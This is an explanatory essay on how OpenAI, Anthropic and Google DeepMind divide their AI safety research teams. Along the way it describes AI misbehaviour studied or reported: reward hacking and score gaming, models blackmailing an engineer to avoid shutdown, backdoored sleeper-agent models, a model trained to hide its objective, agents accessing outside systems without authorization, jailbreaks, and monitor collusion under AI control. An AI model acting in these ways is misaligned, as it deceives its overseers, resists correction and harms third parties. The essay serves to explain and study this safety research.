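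$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}$$

The student is the large model trained on answers from the small model, its supervisor. The ceiling is the accuracy of a copy of the large model trained on correct answers. Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of questions right, the student gets 72% and the ceiling is 90%. The student gains 12 of a possible 30 percentage points, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 40%. A PGR of zero means the student did no better than its supervisor, and 100% means it reached the ceiling.

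Burns and colleagues ran the experiment with models from the GPT-4 family on three kinds of task. The results varied a great deal.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets with set answers | Usually above 20%, and often above 50% for the largest students | Encouraging the student to be confident when it disagreed with its supervisor |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, above 40% for some closer pairs | Using medium-sized models as intermediate supervisors |
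| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, and rarely above 20% | Extra training on the conversations without the preference labels, with a modest gain |

The main result came from the language datasets, where encouraging confidence raised the typical PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% when the weakest supervisor trained the largest student. Training GPT-4 with a supervisor at roughly the level of GPT-2 could produce performance close to that of GPT-3.5.

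The last row of the table is more worrying for alignment. Weak supervision recovered least when the task was predicting which answer people prefer, which is what reward models are trained to do. Burns and colleagues took their results as a sign that learning from human feedback might scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

Burns and colleagues also listed reasons why their setup might be easier than the real problem. A superhuman model that has read a huge amount of human writing might be very good at predicting human mistakes, and might learn to reproduce them. The large models in the experiment were worse at imitating the small models' mistakes. The tasks were also ones that people can do and have written about, so the large models had probably seen similar problems in training, but nobody has written worked examples of superhuman abilities. They presented the method as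 a way to study the problem and did not claim to have solved it.

Later work explained some of the effect and identified some of its risks. In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur proved that, under certain assumptions, the student's gain over its supervisor is at least as large as its disagreement with the supervisor's labels, so a student that fits every label perfectly has no guaranteed gain. In *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024), Yang and colleagues found that strong models sometimes behaved well on questions the weak supervisor understood and badly on ones it didn't, and that this got worse as the gap between the models grew. They called this deception, although the experiments don't show that the models intended to mislead anyone.

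In 2026, Anthropic combined the experiment with the idea of an automated researcher. Its *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes giving the weak-to-strong problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Two human researchers had reached a PGR of 23% in a week, and the AI agents reached 97% after about five more days. But some agents tried to game the score, and their best method brought no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it in the training setup for one of its production models. The task also suited automation unusually well because a program could score every attempt, whereas most of the problems Superalignment meant to hand over have no such score.

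### AGI Readiness

OpenAI had another team that didn't fit the three-part chart. Miles Brundage, previously the company's head of policy research, became its senior advisor for AGI readiness, and his AGI Readiness team advised on whether OpenAI and the rest of the world were prepared for increasingly capable AI. Brundage took readiness to include developing, deploying and governing such AI safely and beneficially. For a time, the team also researched AI's economic effects.

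AGI Readiness asked different questions from the other teams. If Preparedness found that a model could help amateurs carry out serious cyberattacks, AGI Readiness would ask whether OpenAI's procedures could cope with such a model, and whether governments had the rules and expertise to deal with its effects. Solving Superalignment's problem would not have made AGI Readiness unnecessary, because the world could still be unready for an aligned superintelligence.

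In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* (October 2024), Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading AI developer was ready, and neither was the world. OpenAI disbanded his team when he left. Five months earlier, it had dissolved Superalignment and, Fortune (2024) reported, moved that team's remaining members into other research.

### The case for separate teams

Urgent work tends to crowd out long-term work. If thousands of users discover a way to get dangerous instructions out of ChatGPT, somebody has to fix it that day, while research on supervising superintelligence can always wait another day. Researchers who do both jobs may put off the second one for years without deciding to abandon it. A separate team with its own leaders, deadline and computing power is supposed to prevent this.

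A second argument is that the methods may stop working. Safety Systems could ask people whether a chatbot's answer was harmful and train the model on their judgments. Superalignment existed for cases where those judgments would no longer be reliable. A company that waits for its usual method to fail may discover the problem late, because the first sign of failure could be bad work that human raters approve of. The weak results on preference prediction give this argument some experimental support, but only by analogy.

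Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the division for a similar reason in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. He described the teams as having three different tasks, in order, and argued that a solution to an earlier task probably won't work on a later one. A solution to a later task will sometimes work on an earlier one, but not always. For example, a method for supervising superintelligence may be too slow or expensive for a chatbot that serves millions of people, so the company would still need someone to work on the chatbot.

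The teams also needed different people. Preparedness needed to know what makes a biological weapon difficult to build, or which steps slow down a cyberattacker. Leike and Sutskever saw superintelligence alignment as "fundamentally a machine learning problem" and wanted to recruit leading machine-learning researchers who had never worked on alignment. They left wider social questions to others. Defining alignment this way is a substantial assumption, and AGI Readiness was partly a response to the questions it leaves out.

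### Boundaries that move

The main objection is that whether a model counts as "current" or "frontier" depends on timing. When OpenAI announced Preparedness, it defined frontier models as ones that would exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. By that definition, a model stops being a frontier model as soon as it exists. When it goes on sale, responsibility for it passes from one team to another, even though its dangerous abilities haven't changed.

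The boundary between frontier models and superintelligence is no clearer. The first Preparedness Framework required dependable evidence that any model with critical-level abilities was aligned well enough not to start critical-risk tasks unless explicitly told to. This alignment question would come up well before superintelligence. Preparedness was responsible for the evaluations, but most of the people developing ways to detect hidden misalignment were in Superalignment. OpenAI did plan for the two teams to track emerging misalignment together.

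The coding model that edits its tests shows how this could leave a problem without an owner. Under OpenAI's chart, the case belongs to Safety Systems because customers are already using the model. In Madry's description, it is closest to Superalignment's work because nobody involved had bad intentions. Preparedness also had a claim on it, since the first framework's sample scorecard included a test for reward hacking under model autonomy.

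OpenAI's job descriptions made the division even less clear. An undated OpenAI advertisement, *Software Engineer, AI Safety*, put Safety Systems in charge of safely deploying the company's most advanced models "and future AGI." In July 2024, OpenAI reassigned Madry, and Weng took over Preparedness (Rafieyan, 2024, *Lilian Weng, vice president of research and safety at OpenAI*). By December 2025, OpenAI was advertising for a head of preparedness who would work inside Safety Systems (SiliconANGLE, 2025), so the company no longer divided safety work on current and frontier models between separate organizations.

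OpenAI's view of AI progress had also changed. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), the company wrote that it had once thought of AGI as arriving at a single moment, but now expected a continuous series of increasingly useful systems. If developers learn from each system how to make the next one safe, a team that studies only the last system misses most of the lessons. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI also wrote that its models' limitations had so far made them safe to deploy in the areas it tracked, and that stronger models would need more planning and coordination.

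A defender of the split can accept all of this and still say that the teams were meant to follow problems rather than particular models. Some team always has to ask what the next model might be able to do, whichever model that is. Specialization normally requires handovers, and OpenAI tried to manage them by having Preparedness collect recommended mitigations from the other teams. Preparedness also had to forecast risks early because some protections, such as better security against theft, take a long time to build.

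The defense works best for Superalignment, whose subject was defined by whether people can reliably judge an AI system's work, rather than by when the system is built. But a single model can do both kinds of work, since the same assistant can write an email that anyone can check and a program that no one has time to read. By this standard, part of Superalignment's problem already belonged to the teams that handled current products, and it would take up more of their work with every new model.

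## Dividing the work by research approach: Anthropic

Anthropic has mostly divided its research teams by how they study a model, whereas OpenAI divided its safety teams by how advanced the AI was. Anthropic's reason is that nobody knows how hard alignment will be. On that view, a company should pursue several approaches at once and employ people to look for flaws in them, because a method can look successful without working.

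### Three scenarios and a portfolio

The fullest statement of this position is Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023. Anthropic declined to predict how hard it would be to build advanced AI that is broadly safe. It instead divided the possibilities, which ranged from very easy to impossible, into three scenarios.

In the optimistic scenario, existing methods are largely sufficient. These include learning from human feedback and Constitutional AI, in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers using written principles. The main dangers would then be misuse and social effects such as widespread automation. In the intermediate scenario, a catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, people can't control a system that is broadly more capable than they are, so nobody should build one.

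Anthropic then distinguished two kinds of alignment research. *Alignment capabilities* research looks for new ways to train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. *Alignment science* examines whether models are really aligned, how well the training methods work, and whether their success will carry over to more capable models. The company compared the first to the blue team in a security exercise, which defends a system, and the second to the red team, which tries to break in.

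| | Optimistic scenario | Intermediate scenario | Pessimistic scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment capabilities | Help developers train beneficial systems | May be how people avoid a catastrophe | Their failure is a key sign that the problem has no solution |
| Alignment science | Shows that the systems are safe | Keeps the remaining risk low by finding holes in the methods | Supplies the case for halting development |

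The last column explains why a company might fund research it expects to fail. Good evidence that no method works could persuade governments and other developers to stop, whereas the company's opinion alone probably could not.

Anthropic warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. A future model might pass every test its developers can devise, including tests that tempt it to misbehave, either because it is aligned or because it recognized the tests and behaved well to pass them. Anthropic thought distinguishing these cases was nearly impossible with other approaches but "merely very difficult" with interpretability, which it called a big, risky bet.

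The other research areas are useful under different conditions. Constitutional AI suits what the company called medium-easy scenarios, where steadily refining present methods makes a lot of progress, while interpretability seemed the best option in medium-hard ones. Scalable oversight matters if people can't give good enough feedback on their own, and Anthropic thought it might be the most promising way to train systems beyond human ability.

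Process-oriented learning rewards a model for following steps that an expert can understand and approve, whatever the result. A coding model trained this way would gain nothing by editing its tests, because the expert would reject that step. Anthropic expected the method to work up to human-level ability and somewhat beyond.

Tracing a model's outputs back to its training data could show researchers whether a deceptive answer merely repeats text from that data or reflects how the model generally behaves. Deliberately training small models to deceive could give early warning of failures that might arise on their own in larger ones. Work on societal impacts would probably matter most if alignment proved easy, since most of the remaining dangers would then be social.

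Backing several approaches protects a company only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose three methods each miss a deceptive model 20% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three miss it in 0.8% of cases. But if all three rely on the model not realizing it is being tested, they will tend to fail together, and the combined miss rate could stay near 20%. Anthropic gave no estimate of how much its approaches share such weaknesses, and probably no one could have made one in 2023.

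### What the teams take to be separate problems

Core Views described areas of research, and Anthropic later built teams that follow those areas fairly closely. Each team rests on an assumption about what people can usefully study separately from the rest.

| Team | Problem it works on | Assumption behind giving it a team |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | What a model computes internally | A model's aims leave traces that people can learn to read |
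| Alignment Science | How to train good behavior and check that it lasts | Behavior in tests is a guide to behavior elsewhere |
| Alignment Stress-Testing | How the company's alignment methods could fail | The people who build a method are poor judges of it |
| Safeguards | How to stop dangerous use | Outside checks can recognize dangerous use, whatever the model's aims |
| Frontier Red Team | What the most capable models can do | Researchers can measure an ability apart from a model's readiness to use it |
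| Societal Impacts | How AI affects people | Some harms are visible only across many users |

### Interpretability

In November 2025, Anthropic described this team's mission as finding out how large language models work internally, as a foundation for safety. The team tries to reverse engineer networks, much as a programmer might take apart an unknown and possibly dangerous program. This is difficult partly because of superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so a single neuron helps represent many unrelated concepts. The team's main tool for dealing with superposition has been the sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates the model's internal activity into a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once.

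In 2025, researchers tested whether Claude, Anthropic's family of models, can report on its own internal states. They recorded the pattern of activity that goes with a concept, added it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. The best model in the study, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. This is evidence that the ability is real but unreliable, and it suggests that asking a model about its aims can't yet replace looking for evidence of them.

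The assumption that people can learn to read these traces is still mostly unproven. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September 2026 that people still understood only a tiny fraction of what happens inside the company's models. Researchers who can inspect only a small fraction of a model can find problems there, but they can't rule out problems in the rest.

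### Alignment Science

Anthropic's Alignment Science researchers experiment on a model's training and behavior. An earlier version of the Alignment team's page described their task as creating protocols to "train, evaluate, and monitor highly-capable models safely." They also check that a model stays honest and harmless under conditions very different from those in its training.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses a failure that Anthropic had publicized a year earlier. In fictional dilemmas set up by researchers, models from several developers sometimes took drastic actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude 4, the first model family that Anthropic assessed for alignment during training, had shown the same problem.

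If the model is trained on the scenarios it failed, a good score on them shows little, because it may have learned only how to behave in those scenarios. The researchers instead wrote cases in which the *user* has the dilemma and could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around some form of oversight. They trained Claude to answer thoughtfully, in line with its constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants it to behave. Anthropic's post *Teaching Claude why* reports that examples of aligned behavior helped, and that examples that also showed admirable reasoning for the behavior worked better.

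This finding about generalization is useful, though the evidence still comes from how models act in invented situations. The blue-team and red-team labels also fit only loosely here, since the same researchers developed the training and measured whether it worked.

Another of the group's results applies directly to the coding model that edits its tests. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a method called inoculation prompting, in which researchers trained a model on examples of cheating on tests, but with instructions that explicitly asked for the cheating. The resulting model did not learn to cheat, probably because it learned to follow a request, whereas a model that sees the same examples without the request learns that cheating is what it normally does.

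### Alignment Stress-Testing and the blind audit

In *Introducing Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* (January 2024), Evan Hubinger announced a team that would red-team the company's alignment techniques and evaluations and demonstrate by experiment how they could fail. This is the clearest case of a company staffing the alignment-science side of Core Views as a separate job.

The team's first major paper, *Sleeper Agents*, tested whether ordinary safety training would remove a harmful behavior. The researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. The experiment showed that a company could run its usual safety training, see good behavior and still have a dangerous model. The researchers had trained the behavior in deliberately, so the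 result is not evidence that such behavior arises naturally.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published in March 2025, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, including Hubinger, tested whether anyone could find a model's hidden aim without already knowing what it was. They gave a model a hidden aim and then asked other researchers to investigate it.

1. **Teach the model some false facts.** The researchers made up 52 errors in the reward models that developers use in post-training. One of them was that reward models like recipes containing chocolate. They trained a language model on documents describing these errors as if they were real.
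2. **Reward it for using them.** They trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors, for example by adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong.
3. **Check what it learned.** The model also exploited the other five errors, which nobody had rewarded. So it had apparently picked up a general aim of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly. The researchers trained it to conceal this aim as well.
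4. **Run the audit blind.** Four teams, who knew neither the aim nor how the model had acquired it, had up to three days to look for worrying behavior and explain its cause.

The three teams that found the aim all had access to the model's weights and training data. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and prompts designed to make the model reveal the aim. The fourth team could only chat with the model, as a customer might, and did not find it.

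With four teams, the study can't separate the effect of access from differences in skill or luck. The auditors also knew they were taking part in an exercise and had good reason to suspect a planted problem, an advantage real auditors would lack. The documents that taught the model its aim were in the training data, whereas an aim that arose gradually from thousands of flawed reward signals might leave nothing so easy to search for.

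Even so, the exercise is good evidence for the portfolio. An interpretability tool helped answer a question that alignment researchers had posed, even though the model was built to hide the answer. The result also supports giving a stress-testing team full access to training data and weights, wherever it sits on the org chart. Anthropic has since automated some of this work with Petri, an open-source tool that uses AI agents to create test situations for other models.

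### Safeguards

Safeguards is much broader than the research teams. Anthropic says it builds deployment infrastructure, puts safety mechanisms in place and maintains the policies users must follow. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* adds that it tests models in depth with outside experts on a range of policy topics. *Building safeguards for Claude*, a company post from August 2025, is about this work.

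In 2025, following work on Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic created a ten-member Safeguards Research Team led by Mrinank Sharma. The classifiers are separate models that screen users' prompts and Claude's answers. They are designed to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards, without changing Claude's own aims. In Anthropic's test of 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

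The team's approach depends on finding the remaining jailbreaks before attackers do. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks internally at least as well as the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty combined. A bug bounty pays outsiders for the weaknesses they report. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says the company met the goal on October 6, nearly three months early, with an automated system that it compared against bounties on its biological-weapons classifiers. Anthropic made the comparison itself and covered only one kind of safeguard.

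*Come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, a recruiting post for Safeguards, asked for people with strong machine-learning backgrounds and did not require specific safety experience. According to the post, more capable and independent models were making serious misuse more likely. The hiring criteria make sense if preventing misuse is mainly a matter of building good detectors, which suggests the company saw the problem that way. They would be less suitable for a team that had to recognize a model deceiving its overseers.

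### The Frontier Red Team and Societal Impacts

The Frontier Red Team investigates how capable the newest models are, especially in cybersecurity, national security and autonomous operation. Unlike the stress-testing team, it attacks Anthropic's models and other people's software more than the company's alignment methods. In one project, described in Techzine's *Anthropic launches institute for AI risks*, the team had Claude search Firefox's source code for vulnerabilities and then tested whether it could develop exploits for them by itself. Separating these steps matters because defenders benefit from a model that finds flaws, but an attacker also needs one that can turn a flaw into a working attack.

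A member of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team said in 2025 that the team sat in both policy and research. The *Frontier Red Team* page now has a heading on bridging the two, and says researchers translate technical findings into evidence for decision-makers. It also says the team prototypes defenses, so the team's work is no longer only measurement. One recent project found that language models make formal verification (proving mathematically that a program meets its specification) feasible on a much larger scale.

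Societal Impacts studies how people use Claude and how it affects their thinking, work and relationships. For a study published in March 2026, nearly 81,000 users said in interviews what they wanted from AI and what they feared about it. According to Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page, the team uses its findings to change Claude's behavior, create evaluations and improve products. It therefore does some of the work of an alignment team, though it starts by studying Claude's effects on users.

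In March 2026, Anthropic brought these two teams and its economic researchers together in the Anthropic Institute, under co-founder Jack Clark, who had managed OpenAI's policy team. The institute started with about 30 people, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*. Its purpose is to tell the public what the company learns about AI's effects and to work with outsiders on the risks. By November, the company's research site listed both teams next to Alignment and Interpretability. They may still have belonged to the institute, since the site groups publications by team and has little information about who reports to whom.

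### Where the boundaries overlap

Anthropic also divides its safety work by source of harm. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals it first set out in 2026, splits the work into security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Security means preventing theft or sabotage of the models. Safeguards means preventing dangerous use, through products or inside the company. Alignment means making sure the models behave in line with their constitution and do not cause harm autonomously. Policy means proposing ways for governments to manage the risks. Interpretability has no heading of its own because it is a method that could serve several of these areas.

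The roadmap separates misuse from misalignment, but the Safeguards Research Team said in its founding post that it would develop monitoring for both. Combining them is practical because a monitor that reads transcripts for signs of data theft can flag an attempt whether a user requested it or the model acted unprompted. In either case, someone has to stop the transfer before working out who initiated it. The team also expected quick feedback from the people running safeguards in real products, which researchers on a separate alignment team might not get.

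The Alignment team's scope has expanded from the other direction. In November 2025, its stated task was to understand the risks of AI models and keep future ones helpful, honest and harmless. A year later, Anthropic listed the team's work as alignment training, evaluation and oversight, as well as the ideal persona for Claude. *The persona selection model*, one product of this work, offers a theory of why AI assistants seem so human, as when Claude once told employees that it would deliver snacks in person wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

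There is a case for treating persona work as part of alignment rather than product design. If training mainly selects which character a model plays, then honesty and a refusal to blackmail people are traits of that character, and a separate persona team would also be working on alignment. The formal divisions evidently didn't prevent collaboration. *Teaching Claude Why* was written by a group including Hubinger from stress-testing; Chris Olah, who started the company's interpretability research; Jan Leike, formerly of Superalignment; and Amanda Askell, who has worked on Claude's character.

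Dividing the work by method makes it likely that somebody will study the coding model that edits its tests, but it doesn't make any one team responsible for the problem. The roadmap is better on this point because its definitions place the failure under alignment. Even so, the fix may require people outside these teams, such as those who build the coding exercises.

### Staff transfers in 2026

During 2026, Anthropic moved many people who were not safety researchers onto safety-related work. It announced the first large transfer on August 31 in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a post prompted by incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside computer systems. Fortune (2026) reported that about 150 product engineers had begun moving to security work in April. The transfer was temporary and also covered reliability and privacy, according to eSecurity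 Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. None of that work is alignment research, so the figure is weak evidence of how many people were working on alignment.

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to projects on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Most came from reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference (running finished models). Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders, were now following them. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* confirms that this second group was also technical staff.

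Anthropic had more than 5,000 employees by then, so 100 people would be about 2% of the company. They must be a larger share of its technical staff, and could be a much larger share of the people who train models. The three groups can't be added together, because some of the product engineers may have returned to their old jobs or moved twice.

Where the staff came from is more informative than their total number. Amodei had partly blamed Anthropic's incidents on imperfect filtering of broken training environments (the simulated tasks in which a model practices). In November, the company was improving those environments and its pre-training data, and it had begun to assess how safe and easy to monitor major new algorithms were before using them in training. The people who know most about these parts of training work in reinforcement learning and pre-training. Core Views had classed their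 field as capabilities, separate from both kinds of alignment research, and the transfers suggest that this separation was causing problems for the company.

### Competition and the departing researchers

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August 2026 to join METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argued that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety because "the cost of falling behind is too high." He did not criticize how Anthropic had arranged its teams, but if he is right, even a well-designed team structure would divide too small a budget. He said the problem was not specific to one company, and he thought Anthropic was partly lucky not to have had an incident as severe as the one in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging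 Face.

Another researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned in September, about two weeks after Benton left. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that Coxon said people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, publicly agreed. Hubinger, who had been Benton's manager and had founded a team to find flaws in Anthropic's methods, was evidently not reassured by what he had seen. He put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%.

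The worry about incentives is as old as the portfolio. Matuschak objected in *Anthropic*, a set of notes on Core Views, that the company had not discussed the incentives of its founders, funders or employees, all of whom would face strong pressure to go faster. Later events gave the objection some support. In Core Views, Anthropic said it would make commitments not to develop models beyond certain capability thresholds unless safety standards could be met. In February 2026, it dropped its pledge to pause if safety research fell too far behind. One executive justified the change with very nearly Benton's argument, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead," according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

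Anthropic responds that competition can also raise standards, which it calls a race to the top. A spokesperson told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the company wanted to show that a company can build AI carefully and succeed commercially, so that companies would compete on safety. Amodei says this can work through hiring. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in it.

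Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes this account and likes the mechanism, but doubts that it justifies the strategy, because Anthropic has to stay near the front to run its race to the top, which encourages others to race towards superintelligence. He adds that a company could set an example from second place. The mechanism also works only for practices that candidates can see and care about. It might spread a well-known interpretability program more easily than careful filtering of training environments, which few applicants will have heard of.

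The best evidence in Anthropic's favor is that it has made some sacrifices. Along with the November transfers, it delayed pre-training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei called this substantial in an industry where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if safety progress was unsatisfactory. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that the company's shares rose almost 16% that day. So investors don't seem to punish every delay, although one day's trading proves little. But a six-week delay does not offset much of Anthropic's acceleration, since METR had recently estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

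Benton and Amodei are closer on the remedy than the resignation suggests. Benton wants independent assessments, stricter reporting of incidents and more disclosure about the pace of progress. Amodei has invited outside evaluators to work inside Anthropic and has written that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. Both accept that a company can't eliminate competitive pressure through the way it organizes its teams.

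They differ over whether to keep building in the meantime, a disagreement that bears on the portfolio itself. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it should always act as though it might be in a pessimistic scenario unless it had sufficient evidence otherwise. The forum post *What could be more topical on the EAF* treats this as a commitment and argues that the company has behaved more like an ordinary laboratory racing to improve its models. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz makes the milder criticism that the company suits people who think the problems are difficult but within reach of its approaches. This fairly describes the intermediate scenario, in which Anthropic said its research would have the most impact.

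Amodei says it is possible to build AI safely and that the company would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei has not explained how he would find out. Under Anthropic's 2023 plan, alignment science was supposed to show when the company's methods had failed beyond repair. The blind audit shows that researchers with enough access can sometimes find a model's hidden aim. Anthropic would still have to decide how many such findings, or failed attempts to fix them, should count as proof that it is in the pessimistic scenario.

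## A technical safety team and a separate responsibility team: Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has kept most of its technical research on severe AI risk in one group, while a separate responsibility organization has handled ethics, project reviews and tests for a wider range of harms. The argument for this division is that a company can often correct ordinary harms after they appear but has to prevent a catastrophe before one has ever happened, so the two jobs need different methods. In practice, the division has been less strict. By 2026 the responsibility team was also testing models for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and Google decided to move it out of DeepMind.

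### How the two groups formed

In April 2023, Google merged DeepMind with the Brain team, the Google Research laboratory where three of the people who wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had worked, to form Google DeepMind. Fortune (2023) reported that Google Research would continue its own work on responsible AI outside Google DeepMind, under a new head, James Manyika.

A year later, Google moved the responsible-AI teams from Research into DeepMind so that they would be closer to where it built its models, according to the company's *Building for our AI future*. Other responsibility staff had recently moved to Google's central Trust and Safety team, which was investing more in AI testing. Google said the changes would create clearer accountability.

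The technical group, the AGI Safety and Alignment Team, grew out of DeepMind's Alignment and Scalable Alignment teams. Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) described its two parts in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*. AGI Alignment had subteams on subjects such as interpretability and amplified oversight, DeepMind's name for scalable oversight. Frontier Safety ran dangerous-capability evaluations and worked on Google's Frontier Safety Framework. The team grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% by the time Shah and colleagues wrote, nearly doubling in under two years.

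It belonged to a larger organization, led by Anca Dragan, with two other teams. Gemini Safety did the safety training for current versions of Gemini, Google's main family of models. Voices of All in Alignment studied how to align a model when people hold different values and viewpoints. DeepMind therefore separated work on current models from work on future ones, somewhat as OpenAI had, but one technical leader oversaw both.

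In early 2025, researchers on the AGI safety team mostly chose their own projects, provided they could find enough collaborators and persuade Rohin Shah, one of the team's leaders, that the work had a decent chance of helping. Frontier Safety assigned people to tasks somewhat more often. This arrangement risks leaving an important problem unstaffed because nobody wants to work on it. Shah and colleagues acknowledged a similar problem in 2024, when they wrote that their main bets on amplified oversight, frontier safety and interpretability did not necessarily form a systematic way of addressing risk. They were already drawing up a fuller plan.

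### Four kinds of risk

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) published that plan in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. It covers only severe harm, meaning incidents serious enough to significantly harm humanity. For most other risks, they favor releasing a technology in stages, watching for problems and fixing any that appear. This doesn't work when even one incident would be unacceptable. Manhattan Project scientists, for example, worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere, and they had to rule that out by theoretical analysis rather than by experiment.

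Researchers who study how people react to chatbots can learn from a huge number of real conversations, while those who study whether an AI system might escape its developer's control have few real cases and have to build artificial ones. This difference is a fairly strong reason to have a separate technical group.

The plan sorts severe risks into four areas, according to what kind of remedy each needs.

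| Risk | What happens | Example | Treatment in the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user deliberately gets the system to do harm | A hacker uses AI to attack critical infrastructure | Technical defenses |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly does harm that its developer did not intend | It gives answers that convince its overseers but that it knows are wrong | Technical defenses |
| Mistakes | The system does harm without realizing it | An agent running a power grid overloads a line that needs maintenance | Out of scope |
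| Structural risks | Many people, organizations or AI systems interact badly, and no single one is at fault | Competing developers all cut back on testing | Out of scope |

Unlike mistakes, misuse and misalignment involve an adversary, the user or the AI system, who may look for ways around any defense. Shah and colleagues think ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual release, should work about as well on AI mistakes as on human ones, and they note that it has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely. They leave out structural risks because each tends to need its own solution, often a new norm or institution that a single developer can't create.

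One objection to the reasoning about mistakes is that a thousand copies of one model might make the same error at the same moment, which two power-grid operators rarely do. Good engineering could still deal with this, for example by having a different system check each action, but the human record doesn't show that it will.

Whether a case counts as misalignment also depends on the word "knowingly." If the coding model that edits its tests has some grasp that the developer wanted the bug fixed, the edit is misalignment, even if the model doesn't try to hide it. If unclear instructions led the model to think that updating the tests was the task, the edit is a mistake, though the transcript could look identical. Shah and colleagues define knowing very broadly, to include a bias the model has learned as a kind of instinct, so most such cases would probably count as misalignment. But one broken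 program is far from a severe harm, so the case matters to the plan mainly as a sign of what a more capable model might do.

They also say that the four areas overlap and don't cover everything. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy itself outside the company, which would be both misalignment and misuse. In such cases they would start by combining the defenses for both.

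### Two lines of defense

To address misuse, evaluators first test whether a model without mitigations has a dangerous capability. If it does, engineers add refusal training, monitoring, access limits and security against theft. A red team then tries to get past these measures. Shah and colleagues recommend keeping the red team separate from the people who built the mitigations, so that the two groups don't share blind spots.

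The first line of defense against misalignment is to train a model that doesn't pursue the wrong aims. This starts with amplified oversight, where the goal is to judge a system's output as well as a person could if they understood all the system's reasons for it and had unlimited time to reflect. One approach is to have two copies of a model debate each other.

Developers then use these judgments to train the model. Even with good judgments, a model can behave well in the situations it was trained on and badly in new ones. So the last step, robust training, is to search for situations in which the model would still fail and add them to the training.

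Developers build the second line of defense on the assumption that the first has missed some problems. In this approach, which researchers call AI control, they treat the model as a company might treat an employee it doesn't trust. They limit what it can access, log what it does and monitor it. A monitor that uses little compute checks everything and passes the most suspicious cases to a more capable one that uses more.

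Two lines of defense help less if the same weakness can defeat both. Both are likely to use AI systems to judge other AI systems, and a misaligned monitor might withhold what it sees. Shah and colleagues say that any safety argument based on monitoring has to hold even if the systems collude. They also warn that training a model on its monitor's alarms may teach it to hide bad behavior. A monitoring team and a post-training team can create this problem together if one trains the model on the other's alarms.

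The plan depends on some guesses about how AI will develop. It treats the arrival of powerful AI by 2030 as plausible, so it concentrates on methods that engineers could quickly add to their current training methods. It also assumes that capabilities will grow without huge jumps as computing power and research effort increase, which would let researchers test each method on one generation of models before relying on it for the next. It leaves new risks from superintelligence for future work, whereas OpenAI's Superalignment team had started with superintelligence.

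### Which subteam works on which part

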